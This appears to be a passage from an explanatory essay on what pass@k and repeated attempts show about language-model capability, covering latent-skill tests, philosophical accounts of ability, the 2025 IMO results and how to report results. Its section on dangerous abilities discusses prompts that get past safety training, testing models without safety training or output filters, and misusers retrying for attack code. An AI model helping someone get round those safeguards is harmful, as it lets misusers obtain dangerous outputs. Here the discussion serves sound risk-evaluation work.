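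Such a comparison would run a Lean prover at large k before and after reinforcement learning, on theorems outside its training set. The choice of training theorems would matter. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) kept only statements that the model already proved in one eighth to one half of its attempts. This filter ensures that training has successes to reward, but it excludes statements that the model rarely proves.

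### A test for latent skill

Wang and colleagues use thresholds to separate inability, luck and ability. They class a model as incapable of a problem if its p is below about 2.3%, the upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, after 128 straight failures. They class it as capable if its p is at least 12.5%. These thresholds depend only on how often a model succeeds, not on why. Two models could each have a p of 1% on a problem, one because it has the skill but rarely starts in the right way, the other because it guesses. A small change might make the first model succeed often but would probably do little for the second.

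The simplest change is a better prompt. Li and Li's one-line instruction raised Qwen's valid proofs about sixfold, so the model must have had much of the skill already. Zhou and Li tried a more specific prompt on Countdown. Late in training, only 1.8% of the model's attempts reached a solution with a particular opening, such as "4 ×". When the researchers supplied the opening, the model completed such a solution 21.2% of the time. Prompts that only suggested a different method did not restore the lost variety of solutions.

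The opening was a hint, because the researchers chose it knowing that it led to a solution. With four numbers and four operations, there are at most 16 openings, so the hint gave the model up to four bits of information. But the model still had to do the rest of the arithmetic. Given the opening, it could finish these solutions about one time in five, although it had mostly stopped starting them on its own.

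A small amount of training is a more powerful test, but it can add the skill it is supposed to reveal. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models worked solutions to 20 hard problems in each of three rounds, followed by reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A test of latent skill should therefore not include a teacher's solutions.

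Training can also raise scores by correcting the format of answers. Yuan and colleagues found that base models scored higher on every benchmark when the checker accepted a correct answer in any marked box. A tester who doesn't control for format could mistake improved formatting for better reasoning.

A researcher could first run 4,000 more attempts at the invented theorem that a model proved on attempt 400, to check that p is around 0.25%. The researcher could then briefly train one copy of the model on other theorems from the same area, using only Lean's proof checks as feedback and leaving out anything that contains the proof or its main idea. A second copy would get the same amount of training on unrelated theorems. Each copy would then make 400 new attempts at the original theorem.

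If p stayed at 0.25%, each copy would succeed about once. If the first copy succeeded 80 times and the second only once or twice, the model probably had most of the skill and needed a little practice in that area. If both succeeded 80 times, the main obstacle was probably something general, such as writing valid Lean. If neither improved, attempt 400 more likely succeeded by luck, although the skill might also need more practice than a brief training run provides.

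## What "capable" means and which number of attempts fits which claim

Suppose further testing confirms that the model in the invented case has a p of 0.25% on its theorem. Two people might accept that figure and still disagree about whether the model can prove the theorem, because they mean different things by "can". Philosophers have argued for decades about the similar case of a person who does something difficult once, by luck.

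### A lucky bullseye

In the 1970s, the philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. Kenny held that the player still lacks the ability to hit it, so doing something does not prove the ability to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) presents the case as an objection to treating ability as a kind of possibility, since whatever happens was possible.

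*Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern, 2024) quotes Kenny's other example, which is about spelling. Kenny was never sure how to spell "seize", so he guessed and was right half the time. He denied that he could spell the word, even when he got it right. A success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether someone has an ability. Guessing between two spellings succeeds 50% of the time, whereas a 1% success rate on a long proof is far higher than guessing could achieve.

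Boylan's *Does Success Entail Ability?* examines the principle that Kenny rejected, that doing something entails being able to do it. Ordinary speech seems to support it. Once a bad player has hit the bullseye, people will concede that the player was able to hit it on that throw. It also sounds absurd to say "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will."

Boylan's counterexample is a player who never misses the board but often hits the bottom half when aiming for the top, and the top when aiming for the bottom. Before a throw, the player knows the dart will land in one half or the other, but cannot truthfully say "I can hit the top" or "I can hit the bottom". If success entailed ability, one of those claims would have to be true. Boylan then divides the board into a million numbered regions. The dart is certain to hit one of them, yet it would be an incredible boast to say that there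 is a particular region the player can hit.

A long run of attempts has the same structure. If p is 1%, 1,000 fresh attempts will almost certainly include a valid proof. But nobody could pick one attempt beforehand and say that the model can produce a valid proof on it.

Boylan's solution depends on timing. Before the throw, nothing settles where the dart will land, so it isn't true that the player can hit the bullseye. After the dart hits the bullseye, it is true that the player was able to hit it on that throw.

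Mandelkern defends the principle with a case about odds. Susie, a five-year-old, hits the bullseye about once in 1,000 throws. The chance that she will be able to hit it on her next throw seems to be 0.1%. If ability required control over the result, that chance would be zero, since she clearly has no such control. The chance that she can hit the bullseye also differs from the chance that she will. If there is only a 50% chance that she throws at all, the chance of a hit falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit it seems to stay at 0.1%. The evidence for these judgments is fairly thin, because it consists of Mandelkern's intuitions and some informal polling.

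This disagreement matters less for language models than it might seem, because Boylan and Mandelkern are both writing about specific abilities, which concern one occasion. A trained tennis player with no racquet or court nearby lacks the specific ability to serve but still has the general ability. Mandelkern thinks everyone will agree that doing something once doesn't show a general ability. On either account, we can say that the model was able to prove the theorem on attempt 400, but not that this shows a general ability to prove theorems like it.

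The encyclopedia describes the philosopher Romy Jaster's view that a person has a general ability to do something if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to do it. The proportion can be below 100%, since good golfers sometimes miss easy putts. Storrs-Fox treats abilities as a matter of degree, so one person can be better able than another to do the same thing.

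Machine learning researchers have chosen very different cutoffs. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) calls pass@1 "accuracy" and pass@k "capability". It treats a question as within a model's range if p is above a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. With a threshold of 0.1%, a theorem on which p is 0.5% is within the model's range, but Wang and colleagues, whose cutoff is about 2.3%, would class the model as incapable of proving it.

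### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin give a fuller answer in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, they hold that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They use "model" to mean only the function that turns tokens into scores, and they treat the prompt, the temperature, the sampling method and the surrounding software as background conditions. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough, so failures with a bad prompt don't count against the model.

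Harding and Sharadin define trying without assuming that models have intentions. An output counts as a try at a task if aiming at that task is the best explanation of the output. A tester can check this by changing the prompt. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for the sum of 23 and 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, while rewording the question should not. A model told to answer 57 to everything would fail the first check, and one told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 would fail the second. Either could give the right answer without trying to add, and a model that does try can still get the sum wrong.

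By reliability they mean success across a range of suitable problems. They don't set a percentage, and the level required depends on the ability in question. To show why a reliability condition is necessary, they imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its prompt and picks every token at random, like the random typist in the previous section. They think very few claims about UNIFORM's abilities are true.

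If a model has a p of 1% on every theorem of some type and makes a serious attempt each time, it succeeds once per 100 attempts on average. That is unreliable by any ordinary standard, so the model lacks the capability with one attempt per theorem.

Suppose instead that the model declines 99 times in 100, saying the theorem is too hard, and writes a valid proof whenever it tries. Its p is still 1%, but Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards outputs that aren't tries. This model succeeds on all the rest, so by their procedure it has the capability, though they warn that the evidence is weaker when a tester has to discard many outputs. A p of 1% can therefore lead to opposite verdicts, so testers should report how many outputs were real tries.

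The account is harder to apply when a program runs up to 1,000 attempts and returns the first proof that Lean accepts. If p is 1%, the program succeeds on 99.996% of the theorems. The account treats the sampling method as only a background condition, which suggests that the model is capable, but the same reasoning would make UNIFORM capable if it had an astronomical number of attempts. Checking whether UNIFORM tries wouldn't obviously exclude it, because the proof that Lean accepts depends on the theorem.

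One solution is to examine the attempts before Lean selects among them. UNIFORM then fails, because its outputs are unrelated to the prompt, and the 1% model passes. Since the same prompt produces different proofs at a temperature of 1, the tester would have to adjust the check to assess whether the attempts address the right theorem rather than whether the text stays the same.

It is simpler to credit the success to the whole system. Harding and Sharadin similarly suggest treating a model and the very complex software around it as a new model. The encyclopedia also describes the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow abilities, which depend only on a person's internal makeup, and wide abilities, which also depend on the surroundings. Under this distinction, two identical copies of a model have the same narrow abilities, but if only one has access to Lean, only that one has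 the wide ability to find the valid proof among 1,000 attempts.

In December 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested viewing current AI tools mainly as a "stochastic generator" of sometimes clever ideas. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes artificial general cleverness as a more honest label*, he added that partly random methods can solve many problems, especially when strict tests filter out the wrong results. On this description, too, the generator and the filter together produce the success.

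### Olympiad students and their team leader

In July 2025, Tao had already made a similar point about people. That month, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Each scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Models have since done far harder mathematics, but the argument about how to count these results still applies.

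Tao wrote on Mastodon that AI capability can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help a tool receives and on how people report the results, so it is not a single quantity. Olympiad students normally have four and a half hours for three problems, with only pen and paper. Tao imagined giving them several days per problem, or letting the team leader rewrite the questions, provide software and internet access, or steer students away from dead ends. The six team members could work together, or each could give the leader a solution and the leader could submit only the best. If none was good enough, the team could withdraw without anyone knowing it had taken part.

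The students would still have written every solution. But Tao thought a team that might not always reach bronze under normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these altered rules.

Selection alone could have that effect. Suppose each student has a 30% chance of solving any given problem, independently of the others. A student working alone solves five or more of the six problems about 1% of the time. If the leader can recognize a correct solution and submits one whenever any of the six students finds it, the chance on each problem rises to 88%, and the team solves five or more about 85% of the time. If the leader picks at random, the chance stays at 30%. The gain depends on the leader's ability to recognize correct solutions, just as the benefit of repeated attempts depends on the checker.

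The mathematician Emily Riehl made the same comparison in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. She noted that models often use a "best-of-n" strategy, in which they generate several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest. The contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organizers couldn't validate how much computation the companies had used, whether people had helped or whether the results were reproducible.

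Best-of-n differs from Tao's example in that Tao's team leader is an outside expert. When a model chooses among its own solutions without help, the choice is part of what the system can do, and the user receives a single answer. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the experimental models had only one submission per problem and still produced five proofs without a logical gap. Epoch AI took this as evidence of greater reliability but not of a new ability, because earlier systems had already solved problems about as hard. OpenAI also said its model recognized that it had no correct solution to the sixth problem, whereas the model in the invented case did not recognize any of its 399 failures.

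Best-of-n also makes attempts harder to count. MathArena, a project that tests publicly available models on contest problems, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro four times on each Olympiad problem. In each run, the model wrote 32 solutions and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament. Epoch AI describes the result as best-of-4, but the model wrote 128 solutions to each problem.

Some people thought Tao was too strict. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), accepted Tao's objections but argued that they matter mainly for comparing one model with another. He thought it was fair to let a test run many copies of a model at once, since computers can do this in practice. He also argued that 99.99% of high-school students would almost always score zero even with most of Tao's changes.

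Arithmetic supports Mowshowitz's last point. Choosing the best of six solutions can multiply a student's chance of solving a problem by at most six, which helps little if that chance is practically zero. The size of n matters, though, because choosing the best of 10,000 might help a good deal.

Tao warned against simple comparisons when the competing teams choose their own test conditions, and said that he wasn't referring to any single result. A commenter in the online discussion *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* misread him as saying that nobody can compare AI with humans, and called this a form of denial. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did use different conditions. OpenAI said that its model worked within the students' time limits, without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind gave its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints, and let it explore several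 solutions in parallel.

People and machines can be compared fairly in more than one way. To test whether a model would win a medal under the students' rules, one has to apply those rules, including the limit of one submission. But someone who wants a problem solved by a deadline has no reason to care whether six students or 10,000 copies of a model worked on it, as long as the answer is right and the price is acceptable.

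### Matching the number of attempts to the claim

Different claims about a model call for different measurements.

| Claim | Evidence that fits it |
|---|---|
| The theorem is true | One proof that a sound checker accepts, for a statement that matches the original |
| This system can prove theorems of this kind | Pass@k at the system's stated budget |
| A single query will probably give a correct answer | Pass@1 |
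| The model gets it right every time | Success on all of k attempts |
| Somebody could misuse the model to do this | Pass@k with the misuser's budget, prompts and tools |

The second row applies only if the people using the system also have the checker. If a company measures pass@100 with hidden tests and sells the model to customers who have no tests, it is advertising a success rate that those customers can't obtain. Reporting pass@1 avoids this problem.

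Success on all k attempts, often written pass^k, is the strictest measure in the table. For a single problem its probability is pᵏ, which falls as k grows, while pass@k rises. If p is 90%, ten attempts will almost certainly include at least one success, but all ten will succeed only 35% of the time. Even if p is 99%, the chance that 100 attempts all succeed is 37%. This figure matters for software that calls a model 100 times in a row with nobody checking the steps.

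Testers can estimate the chance that all k attempts succeed with the counting method that Chen and colleagues used for pass@k. They calculate how often k attempts, picked at random from the recorded ones, are all successes. If Lean accepts eight of a model's ten proofs, the estimated chance of five successes in five attempts is 22%.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses both the lenient and strict measures. With four attempts per task, the "ceiling" is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once, and the "floor" is the share that it solves all four times. In an invented example with ten tasks, a model always solves nine and never solves the tenth, so both figures are 90%. If the model can no longer solve three of the nine, both figures drop to 60%. If it still solves all nine, but each on only some of the four attempts, the ceiling stays at 90% and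 the floor drops to zero.

The average success rate can hide this difference. A model that succeeds in 24 of its 36 attempts at the nine tasks, and in none of its four attempts at the tenth, also averages 60%. A checker and some retries might fix its problem, but they would not help a model that had lost three tasks entirely.

The floor and the ceiling both depend on using four attempts. A task with a p of 90% misses the floor about a third of the time, and a task with a p of 10% reaches the ceiling about a third of the time. High reliability takes many more attempts to establish. A model has to succeed 299 times in a row on a single problem to show with 95% confidence that p is above 99%.

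### Dangerous abilities

Someone who wants to do harm with a model can retry too, and may need only one success. Harding and Sharadin note that for harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, evaluators may be concerned if the model succeeds in any situation. Pass@1 is therefore a poor measure of this risk. If a model writes working attack code once in 1,000 attempts, its pass@1 is 0.1%, but someone who makes 2,000 attempts has an 86% chance of getting the code.

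A safety test with only a few attempts can easily miss this. After ten failures in a row, p could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To be 95% confident that a misuser who makes k attempts has less than a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, an evaluator needs about 28 × k attempts, all of them failures. That is 2,800 attempts for a misuser who makes 100, and 28,000 for one who makes 1,000. These numbers are optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the misuser uses the evaluator's prompt and learns nothing from the failures.

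Evaluators have some ways to avoid such long runs. If they can see the model's token probabilities, they can multiply these to calculate how likely the model is to write a particular harmful text, even one too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. The result is only a lower limit on the chance of that harm, because other texts might also cause it. Harding and Sharadin also suggest a small amount of extra training, much like the test for latent skill in the previous section.

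Counting every possible success would overstate the danger, however, because a misuser also has to recognize the success. Even UNIFORM would be dangerous by that standard. Someone who wants hate speech can read the output, and someone who wants attack code can run it against a copy of the target software. But a recipe for a toxin might take weeks to test in a laboratory. If the misuser can test only five recipes and can't otherwise tell good ones from bad, a p of 1% gives about a 5% chance of finding one that works, however many recipes the model writes.

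A risk evaluation should therefore set k to the number of attempts a misuser could check. This number may grow as models get better at judging their own work, since a model that can rank 1,000 recipes correctly would remove most of the laboratory work.

Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training mostly changes how often a model tries to do something harmful, not how often it succeeds when it tries. A test that counts refusals as failures may then give a p of zero for a model that would succeed if someone found a prompt that got past the training. To measure the ability, evaluators have to look for such prompts or test a version of the model without the safety training.

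Even a perfect output filter would remove an ability only from the product, not from the underlying model. Whether to test the product or the model depends on what a misuser controls. Customers of a commercial chatbot can usually change only the prompt, so the test for them should include the filter. Anyone who has the model's weights can run it without the filter, so the test for them should leave it out.

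Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what somebody can do with it. They point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that could not create it alone. Measuring what people can do with a model requires a test in which people use it, and no number of automated attempts can replace that test.

Rare failures can also cause harm when nobody is trying to misuse the model. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in a million answers and answers ten million questions a day, about ten people a day will receive such advice. This estimate requires only p and the number of queries, not pass@k.

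### A sentence for reporting a result

The researcher in the invented case could replace "the model has proved the theorem" with a longer sentence:

> The model proved one of 200 theorems, on its 400th attempt at that theorem. It had up to 400 fresh attempts at each theorem, with one fixed prompt, a limit of 8,000 tokens per attempt and no human help. Each run stopped at the first proof that Lean accepted.

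Readers can tell from the limit of 400 attempts and the stopping rule that the run ended because of the success, so they can calculate a range for p instead of trusting 1/400. They can use the figure of 200 theorems to count the failures. The word "fresh" means that no attempt was a repair of an earlier one, and the token limit shows how much work one attempt could involve. For an agent or a repair loop, a limit in dollars or hours would be more informative.

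"Lean accepted" is enough only if the report also gives the version of Lean, the permitted axioms and the name of whoever compared the formal statement with the original theorem. If a person or another model checked the proof instead, the report should give that checker's error rate on similar attempts. A claim of "no human help" should apply to the whole project, including any rewording of the prompt after early failures. If someone did help, the report should quote what they contributed, so readers can judge whether it was encouragement or a mathematical idea.

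A researcher who wants to claim more than this needs more data. Estimating p would require more attempts at the same theorem, and making a claim about similar theorems would require testing the model on a new set of them, chosen before the test.

Headlines have no room for most of this, but "AI proves one of 200 theorems in up to 400 tries each" would fit.
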